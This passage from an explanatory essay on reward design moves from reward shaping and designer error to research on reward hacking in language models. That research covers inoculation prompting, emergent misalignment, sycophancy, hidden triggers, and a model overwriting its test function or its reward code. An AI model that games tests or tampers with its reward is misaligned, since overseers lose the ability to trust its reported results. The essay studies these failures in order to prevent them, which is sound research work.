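The last column adds up to zero, so the robot gains nothing by going round. If it delivers the letter, it loses the same 2 points of potential on the last step. Its total is then 0.90 + 0.72 + 0.81 × (5 − 2) = 4.05, the same as without the bonus, but it now gets positive feedback on its first step.

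Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other form of added reward always preserves the best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* say this proof needs an extra assumption about how the environment moves between states. The notes also point out that in 1975 Porteus had described transformations that preserve the best policy.

Potential-based bonuses are altered feedback, since the robot receives 0.9 for a step that has no value in itself. Unlike the report of 20 for B, they don't change which behaviour is best, even if the designer is wrong about the learner. A bad potential can still slow a learner down or mislead a short-sighted one, because the guarantee covers the best policy and not what a limited learner does before finding it.

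Devidze (2024) notes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the most helpful potential is the true value of being in each state. For the robot, that is 4.05 in the hall, 4.5 on the stairs and 5 on the landing. Every correct move then earns zero in total and taking the lift earns −1.36, so a robot that looks only one step ahead will deliver the letter. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task.

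Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates already include the potential. For Q-learning and similar methods, the bonus therefore changes only where learning starts. But the bird that couldn't see the worm needed a reason to keep exploring for its whole life. Sorg and colleagues also draw this contrast, noting that shaping aims to reach the final behaviour sooner, whereas some limited agents do best if they never settle into a fixed behaviour.

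Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. People who give rewards while they watch would find the guarantee even harder to meet. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that if only the final state matters, a teacher's rewards would have to add up to the same total along every path, which means keeping track of an enormous amount of information. They avoided this by treating feedback from 26 volunteers on the game Pac-Man as judgments of single actions, each with a 70% chance of being right. The judgments influenced which actions the learner tried, while the game's score remained the reward. On one of two boards, the average score over 1,000 games was 413, compared with 354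 without a teacher.

### Designers who tune by trial and error

The optimal reward problem assumes that someone searches properly for the reward. Most designers instead write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward function this way. The paper's main objection is that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm may fail with another.

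Booth and colleagues reused the world of food and water. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, changing either the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) or the discount factor γ. They then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. For each pair of settings, they ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores on the true measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

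| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward function kept the agent fed for roughly 94,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and only about 13,000 with 0.99. The discount factor partly determines what the agent is trying to achieve, so some change in the ranking is unsurprising. But the learning rate doesn't affect the goal, and the correlation was almost as low when only the learning rate changed.

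Next, they gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward function, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. On average, each participant tried 4.1 reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone, but 97% of participants added other rewards.

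Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid if the best policy for it scored as well as the best policy for the true measure. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants submitted a valid one, but only 47% did in the hardest, with food and water in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for that reward function is to stand by the water and drink forever. Like this one, 83% of participants judged each state by how good it seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which the designer of the letter robot also overlooked.

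To measure overfitting, the researchers tested each participant's reward functions with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier attempt beat the final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps, out of a million, with any of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm in favour of one that scored 1,031.

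The 68% figure calls for caution because the test replaced each participant's own algorithm with a standard one. It therefore penalized people for fitting the reward to the learner they had chosen, which is what designers are meant to do in the optimal reward problem. Such a reward becomes a problem when somebody uses it with a different learner or as the measure of success. The study also covered only one small world, seven of the "experts" were undergraduates, and no comparison group designed rewards in another way. The finding that 53% had described the wrong task is more worrying, because even a perfect learner would have learned the wrong behaviour from those rewards.

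Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This would prevent much of the harm from overfitting, but it wouldn't help a designer whose description of the task is wrong.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way for the learner to deal with such mistakes. This paper considers a limited designer, whereas Singh and colleagues had considered limited agents. The learner therefore treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants, valid for the setting she had in mind when she wrote it.

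Their example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests her reward function on maps with only grass, dirt and targets, and it works well. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The proposed robot assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the setting where they test them:

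$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

The designer wrote down the weights $\tilde w$, but the weights she really wants are $w^*$. The feature totals $\tilde\phi$ come from the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces on the test maps, and β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true weights are likely. Because the test maps have no lava, the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The evidence therefore fits a lava weight of −100 as well as one of +100, and the robot's estimate reflects this uncertainty about whether lava is bad.

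The robot then draws a sample of likely weights and picks the path that does best when each cell is scored by whichever sampled weights are worst for that cell. Since lava might be terrible, the robot goes around it. One way to approximate the calculation is to work out how the robot would behave on the test maps, treat that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary IRL.

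In simple tests, where the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, it went to the target that both recognized. In a harder test, the robot had 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature, and 5% of the cells on the new maps were lava. The method still worked well if the designer based the reward on the raw readings. If she based it on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, both the new robot and the literal one did worse, partly because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

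This robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. The designer could also reduce the uncertainty by testing her reward function in more settings, much as Larian and colleagues took feedback from several environments.

Booth and colleagues think their results support inverse reward design, because many of their participants' reward functions worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the method assumes that designers' mistakes are random, and judging states one at a time is a systematic mistake. A robot using this method would treat the reward for standing by the water as good evidence that the designer wanted it to stand there, unless its model of designers accounted for this common error.

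The method could also help when a designer has deliberately fitted rewards to a learner, because the calculation of $\tilde\phi$ includes a model of the agent the designer expected to use. Suppose an unbiased learner finds the values 6, 20 and 15 in an old file and knows that they were meant for a learner that halves B. It can work out that the earlier learner would have chosen B over A and C over B, infer that the designer wanted those choices, and make them itself. This works only if the file records which learner the numbers were for.

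*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a reward function that a person wrote, and corrects it with comparisons. The method trains an agent on that reward function and has people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy. It then changes the reward only for steps where it was wrongly high. For the letter robot, people would prefer a delivery to another lap, and the method should correct the bonuses that gave the laps a high reward.

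### Automatic and adaptive rewards

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, reports that Ma and colleagues used them to design better rewards for complex robot skills than people did. *RF-Agent* (2026) has a language model write reward functions as code and then trains an agent with each one. The language model receives the agent's success rate and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, then writes new versions, sometimes by combining the best parts of several earlier ones.

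This method is similar to Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, except that a language model chooses the candidate rewards. It keeps a task score separate from the reward, as Booth and colleagues recommend. The rewards it finds will probably still be overfitted to the learning algorithm used in the search, but a program can repeat the search for a new learner more easily than a person can. The method also needs a task score that reflects what the designer wants, and writing one can be as hard as writing the reward.

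*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to replace trial and error altogether. It starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, identifies the objectives and selects features that represent them. People then compare pairs of behaviours chosen to reveal how they would trade one objective against another, and their answers are used to set the weights. The resulting reward function is meant to express what people want, whatever algorithm learns from it.

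Devidze, who also co-wrote *Learner-aware Teaching*, instead fits the reward to the learner's current behaviour. In each round, the teacher looks at the learner's policy and chooses the most informative reward function for it from a permitted set. The learner trains on that reward, and the teacher chooses again. Learners that start with different policies therefore get different rewards for the same task, and each learner's reward changes as it improves. The teacher needs to know the optimal policy in advance, so this method suits tasks that somebody has already solved. Devidze also proposes a version without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own bonuses while it explores.

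## Shaping what language models learn from feedback

Researchers could find good rewards for small agents by simulating each agent's whole life under thousands of candidate rewards. Training a large language model that many times would cost too much, so its developers need to predict what feedback will do before they give it. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a theory of how reward changes a network, and later experiments on language models allow a partial test of it.

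### Reward as a chisel

Turner describes reward as something that chisels habits of thought into a network. The argument starts from how the number enters training. In the simplest method of the kind it covers, an agent takes an action *a* in a situation *s* and gets a reward *r*. Training then changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

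The gradient is the direction that makes *a* more likely in *s*, and η is a small constant. The reward sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The network may never receive the reward as an input.

The second premise is that this change strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" and "the evening will be fun". Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. If the person had gone out thinking that pizza would activate his reward circuitry, that thought would have grown stronger too.

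It follows that an agent will come to seek reward for its own sake mainly if thoughts about reward were already guiding it. A robot rewarded for putting away trash in a blue room could in theory learn to act for the sake of blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason to expect it to think about reward than about the walls. The last step in the argument is that the reward number needn't measure how good an outcome is, which designers who use reward shaping already accept.

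The opposing view is that a capable model may come to pursue the reward itself, so the reward should be accurate. Such a model would look for whatever scores highest and exploit every inaccuracy, including any the designer added to help it learn. For example, a model rewarded for noticing trash might scatter trash so that it can notice more.

One argument for this view is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things all earn the same reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want other things. This reply works as long as the different aims earn equal reward. But if training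 contains a loophole that gives reward without any trash being put away, an agent that seeks reward will use it and one that cares about trash won't, so training will favour the agent that seeks reward.

Another argument appeals to theorems that some algorithms always end up with the best policy for their reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume an agent that tries everything. A person who tried everything would end up crossing the world to take a very rewarding drug, but people avoid this by never trying it. A commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted that they deviate in the ways Turner described, since developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward.

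Language models raise a problem that the essay left open. They are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen. Turner has since conceded this. The training text also includes many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and models may imitate them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it on its own.

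Many readers thought that *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on the training signal in a way its trainers didn't intend, had already refuted the essay. Turner answers that the term covers two things. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended solution, but this doesn't show that reward is its goal. A model that rewrites the program that calculates its reward would be better evidence. When Anthropic led a Claude model step by step towards opportunities to do this, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is strong evidence about tampering by that model, but a model could also choose ordinary actions because they score well. Turner accepts that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can produce the same action.

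For a teacher, the two views differ less than they seem to. Both predict that a model rewarded for a hack will hack more. They disagree about errors in the reward that the model hasn't come across yet, which are harmless if reward only reinforces what the model has already done, but dangerous if the model is looking for them.

### Correct answers that teach hacking

If training strengthens whatever led to an answer, it should matter why a model answered correctly, as well as whether it did. Azarbal and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2025 experiment and found that removing explanatory context from training examples increased reward hacking, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

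The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with a few tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty one as a special case, which counted as a hack. A *system prompt*, a general instruction placed before the task, told the model to pass the tests even if that required a hack. The model hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem and selected ones without hacks. They then used another language model and their own reading to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 honest examples.

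They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these examples. When they kept the original system prompt, hacking fell on new problems of the same kind. When they removed the prompt from the examples, hacking rose above the model's rate before fine-tuning, even though every answer it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning the model wrote before each answer may explain why. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one case the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model saw the mistake, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct function. A judge who looks only at the function would approve it, but a model that trains on the example also learns to think about working around tests, without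 seeing any instruction that would explain the thought.

The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, training without the prompt left more hacking than training with it, so the effect is unlikely to come entirely from a hidden transfer of traits between copies of one model.

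Critics pointed out that developers already write answers under a detailed prompt and train on them without it when they want a model to behave as if the prompt were always there. On this reading, the only surprise is that the effect survived the removal of every hack. Critics also suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, which then follow the reasoning. This would explain the fall in the two GPT-4.1 models, whose own reasoning was probably more focused on hacking than the examples were. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test this explanation, and the researchers agreed that such a test would be valuable.

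They also reported that training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. But the model trained on hacks was trained with the encouraging prompt, and such a prompt can itself limit what a model learns, so the comparison makes the honest examples look worse than they were.

Turner, who worked on the experiment, saw it as a success for the chisel view. It shows that examples with equally good answers can produce different learners, depending on the accompanying reasoning and prompt. It is weaker evidence that training strengthens the computations that originally produced an answer. As one critic noted, training on a text makes that text more likely through whatever change is easiest, which may be to a different computation. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples rather than rewards, and the researchers thought the effect they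 found was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Taking away a prompt that accounted for the model's interest in tests made hacking worse. *Inoculation prompting* does the reverse, and adds a prompt that accounts for bad behaviour in the training examples. Tan and colleagues published the method in October 2025, at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. It works like this:

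1. The developer has examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted, such as programs in good Python that merely return the result a test expects.
2. She adds an instruction to each request that asks for the unwanted part, for instance code that works only on the given test.
3. She trains the model on the new requests and the old answers.
4. She removes the instruction when people use the model. She can also replace it with the opposite, such as a request for a general solution.

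This changes the context of the feedback, like the teacher who turned on the light instead of doubling the value of B. The developer can't easily correct the answer, so she changes the request to fit it. For example, a program that passes only one test is a bad answer to a request for a sorting function, but it is a good answer to a request for a program that passes only that test.

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on solutions to school mathematics problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal letters. In another test, half the training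 answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the model learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half alone, it reliably answered in French.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method in four more practical settings. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

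| Task | Unwanted habit in the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving a higher score if the review mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user | 0.57 |
| Replying persuasively on Reddit | Insulting people | 0.69 |

In all four settings, suitable instructions reduced the habit and mostly preserved the skill. On the programming task, one model trained only on hacks, and with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct programs than before training. Instructions on irrelevant matters, such as avoiding C#, did much worse. In the divisor task, correct labels again taught a bad lesson. The user was right in every training example, so agreeing was always correct, but the model learned to agree with wrong answers too.

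The method may matter most for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in general. Tan and colleagues produced it by training models on insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but odd preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misalignment. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, because the instruction accounted for malice but not for insecure code.

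These were fairly small fine-tuning experiments. For the reinforcement learning that a company uses on its own models, the main evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team found inoculation prompting cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. That figure measures the wider misalignment, not how often the model kept hacking.

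### Explaining away

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. When a model is told that it always speaks Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training changes the model little. They tested this by first teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish almost as well as the direct instruction did. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

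Wichers and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Let *T* measure how strongly a model shows some trait. Training with the instruction in place raises or lowers the trait until it reaches the level in the data, and a fraction *k* of this change carries over to ordinary use:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,\big(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}}\big).$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels without the instruction before and after training, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level with the instruction before training. Suppose a model starts with 20 points of flattery out of 100, the data contains 70, and *k* is 1.

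| Instruction during training | Flattery it brings out beforehand | Flattery in ordinary use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70 |
| Mild request for flattery | 45 | 45 |
| Request that matches the data | 70 | 20 |
| Request for worse than the data | 80 | 10 |

In the last row, the answers are less flattering than the model predicted, so training reduces flattery below its original level. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project said that the method seems to work by prompting worse behaviour than the data contains. The original theory was that it works by making the instructions match what training reinforces.

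The formula also predicts when the method will fail. If an instruction also brings out the wanted trait, the model has less of that trait left to learn. In one test, the data was playful and brief, and asking for brevity let the model learn playfulness with almost none of the brevity. In another, the data was empathetic and playful, and asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. The formula predicts less well for a model that couldn't yet follow instructions. None of the instructions made that model hack before training, yet they still worked as inoculations.

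Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place inoculation in a more general theory of "explaining away". They start from the usual aim in training language models, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal result is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x).$$

The original model gives answer *y* to request *x* with probability $\pi_0$, and the trained model gives it with probability $\pi^*$. Each $c_i$ scores how clearly the answer shows one feature that the feedback favours, such as accuracy or flattery. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original, and *K* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the features are independent, each adds a separate term, and the developer can try to cancel the term for flattery while keeping the one for accuracy.

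She can do this in several ways. She can subtract a flattery score from the reward, or remove the examples in which flattery explains why people preferred an answer. She can also push the model's internal activity towards flattery during training, so that it does not have to learn it, or ask for flattery in the prompt. On this account, correcting the reward and changing the context both remove the same term.

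The equivalence is exact only if the target of training stays fixed. When a model learns from fixed examples, and an instruction already produces the flattery in them, the model has no more flattery to learn. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and flattering ones still get higher rewards, so the instruction can also lead it to flatter more. Riché and colleagues list this as a known drawback of inoculation, since the prompt can shift the model's exploration towards strategies the developer wants to avoid.

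### Leaks and hidden triggers

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that their models very rarely gave misaligned answers in ordinary use but did so more readily under certain system prompts, including one that only told the model what kind of code it writes. The conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* replaces the subtitle's claim that the method "can suppress" traits with the more cautious "can reduce". When Wichers and colleagues openly asked inoculated models for bad behaviour, two of the six they tested complied more than models trained without the method.

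The triggers can be hard to predict. Riché and colleagues could bring back the trait with prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its structure or shared some of its words. A developer who adds "you are not a malicious assistant" as a safeguard might therefore trigger malicious behavior.

Small changes in wording also matter during training. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for, and the model has to be able to produce it and not refuse. Models trained to refuse hate speech still refused when instructed to produce it, so the instruction did not stop them from learning hate speech from the data.

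Riché and colleagues' *inoculation adapters* avoid the last problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. They train one adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second on the mixed data. They then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. This worked on hate speech, and on a cipher that no prompt could get the model to use. The basic version left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than prompting did, but it also preserved less of the wanted behaviour. Across all nine tests, the margins of error were too wide to show how much better adapters are.

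A more basic criticism is that some of the apparent benefit doesn't depend on the instruction's content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can also keep traits from appearing when the prompt is absent. The model learns to show the behaviour only when it sees that prompt, which they call *conditionalization* and which corresponds to a low value of *k* in Wichers and colleagues' formula. Suppose an irrelevant prompt leaves flattery at 20 before training, and only a fifth of the change from training carries over when the prompt is removed. Flattery then rises to 30 instead of the 70 it would have reached with ordinary training, which looks like successful inoculation. But a useful skill that should have risen from 30 to 80 reaches only 40.

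An obvious remedy is to vary the instruction's wording between examples, so that the model can't attach the behaviour to one fixed phrase. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that this sometimes restores the skill but often also brings back much of the unwanted trait. The size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the experiment, and Riché and Warncke couldn't quantify it.

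Conditionalization probably doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions did much worse than relevant ones on every task where they compared the two, and in a separate test of eight traits they estimated *k* at close to 1. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. The criticism still applies when a study measures the skill on familiar tasks and the unwanted trait on unfamiliar ones, because a low *k* could then hide the trait and leave the skill looking intact.

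Training a model beforehand to think well of reward hacking doesn't seem to substitute for the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then trained on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests it could pass by cheating. As the subtitle states, the documents did not inoculate the model against emergent misalignment.

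### Correcting the reward instead

If a developer can recognise a hack, she can stop rewarding it. One benchmark compared this with inoculation in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was rewarded for solving programming problems, but it could replace run_tests(), the function that checked its solutions, with its own version. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered this loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it was hacking 79% of the time.

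The researchers used various monitors to detect hacks. For each detected hack, they either subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution or left the hack out of training. They did three training runs in each setting.

| Intervention | Average hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | about 0% |
| Leaving hacks out, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
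| Penalty, monitor made wrong 10% of the time | 15% |
| Penalty, monitor that reads the model's internal activity | 0% |

With a perfect monitor, both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without any loophole. Inoculation gave only modest protection, which varied a lot between runs, and it reduced programming skill somewhat. These results fairly clearly favor correcting the reward, at least in one small model with one known loophole and a monitor that catches most hacks. A language model the researchers used as a judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on poor monitors also made the model worse at programming, probably because they fell on some code that didn't exploit the loophole.

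Two of the results fit the lesson of the 146 honest examples. When the researchers left every successful hack out of training, the model still tried to replace the test function in otherwise correct answers, and hacking slowly increased. The monitor of internal activity was right 80% of the time, yet it did better than the one that was right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have detected early signs of hacking. If so, it was correcting something closer to the model's reasons than to its answers.

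Kohonen argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking at all. On this view, they should use it to stop a model from drawing the wrong general lesson from mixed data, as in emergent misalignment. Anthropic's result is an example of this use, so it doesn't conflict with the benchmark, which counted the hacks themselves. A developer could penalise the hacks she can detect and inoculate against the wider effects of those she misses.

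One advantage of inoculation in reinforcement learning is that the instruction can be more general. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's training, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for fixed examples. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model reads the instruction before it writes the hack, so the hack is a response to it. With fixed examples, someone else wrote the hack without seeing the instruction, so only an instruction that closely describes the hack will account for it.

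Changing which problems the model trains on can help too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training on easier problems slowed hacking, reduced it overall and preserved the performance gains. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not just postponed the hacking. This is the simplest form of selected feedback. A model that can earn the reward by solving the problem has less to gain from a loophole, and the developer doesn't have to give it a false reward or a strange instruction.

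Sometimes a developer knows how the feedback is wrong but can't correct it or choose better tasks. For these cases, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the model a description of whoever judged each training example. When people use the model, it is given a description of an ideal judge, who did not appear in training. Inoculation tries to stop flawed feedback from affecting later behaviour, while this method tries to teach the model how its behaviour should change as the judge improves.

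In one test, a model checked simple sums that a user had worked out. It got 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily agreement pleased the judge. If all these values are equally common, *s* averages 1, so a model that can't see *s* earns the same on average whether it accepts or rejects wrong sums. Models trained without a description of the judge accepted 47.9% of wrong sums, about the same as before training. Models that saw the description learned when agreeing earned more points, and accepted only 21.6% when told that the judge couldn't be swayed at all. That figure is an average over nine runs, of which six learned to use the description and three stayed about as sycophantic as before.

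The other test used political articles, some with a progressive slant and some with a conservative one. A model trained on them without labels was even-handed in 49.8% of cases. When labels stated each article's slant and the model was asked at the end for an unbiased article, the figure was 64.8%. Randomly shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the content of the labels mattered. The original model, not trained on the articles, scored 82.0% but refused to answer more often. Accurate labels therefore undid a little under half of the damage from the biased data, and a developer who could leave the articles out would get a more even-handed model.

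## How people give feedback, and whether they can be trained to teach

To describe a judge to a model, as Harris and colleagues proposed, a developer needs to know how the judge behaves. Most methods so far assume some pattern of behavior, for instance that people usually choose the best option or that they teach like an ideal teacher. Experiments suggest that people do fit their feedback to the learner, but often not in the way the learner's algorithm was designed for.

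### Showing and praising

People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had people cross a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. People who knew that an observer would try to learn from them which colours were safe took more revealing routes than people who were simply playing, as a Bayesian model of teaching had predicted. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms learned more from these routes. However, a later reanalysis of the data questioned whether a learner should count on people to teach.

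Praise is harder to interpret than a demonstration. Suppose a dog called Fido starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the house is in the top right corner. His owner wants him to walk up the left side and along the top, and keep out of the garden, which fills the other four tiles. She praises him for each correct step, a reward of 0.5, and scolds him for each step into the garden, a reward of −0.5.

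Fido could treat the praise as a message about which steps are right. He would then work out which route she has in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a route she might want, *h* is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is her response to action $a_i$ in place $s_i$. Praising a few steps is enough to lead this dog to the house.

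But Fido could also treat praise as something to collect. He can walk up, up and right for three praises, go down through the garden for two scoldings, and step back onto the path for another praise. Each lap earns him 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and he can repeat it forever. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, circling is worth more than going home:

| What Fido does | Total |
|---|---|
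| Walks to the house | 1.72 |
| Circles through the garden forever | 2.04 |
| Walks back and forth on the path, if she praises every step on it | 5.00 |

The robot that kept taking the lift to collect bonuses had the same problem. An owner who expected Fido to collect praise would avoid the problem by praising the early steps less or scolding him more.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people do this. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) included the same two experiments and several more. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding and praise to treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment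 to nothing.

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, based on their own judgments of what dogs like. The loop through the garden earned 1.20 on average. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step on the path, even one away from the house, which makes an even easier loop. The wording of the scale didn't seem to matter. In a version with 80 people, loops were created by 36 of the 40 who could respond only physically, with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and by 35 of the 40 who could respond only with words.

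People might stop rewarding the loops once they see a dog improve. To check this, the researchers had 37 people train one dog for eight days. The participants believed they were teaching the dog, but its progress was programmed in advance. On the last day it walked the loop through the garden, and people still gave it 0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. It then earned 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. People do seem to praise a dog less once it is trained, but a dog that collects praise would have started walking the loop long before then.

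In a third set of experiments, people trained simulated dogs (children in one version) that actually learned from the feedback. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) reports that dogs programmed to treat feedback as communication learned the path faster than dogs programmed to maximize feedback.

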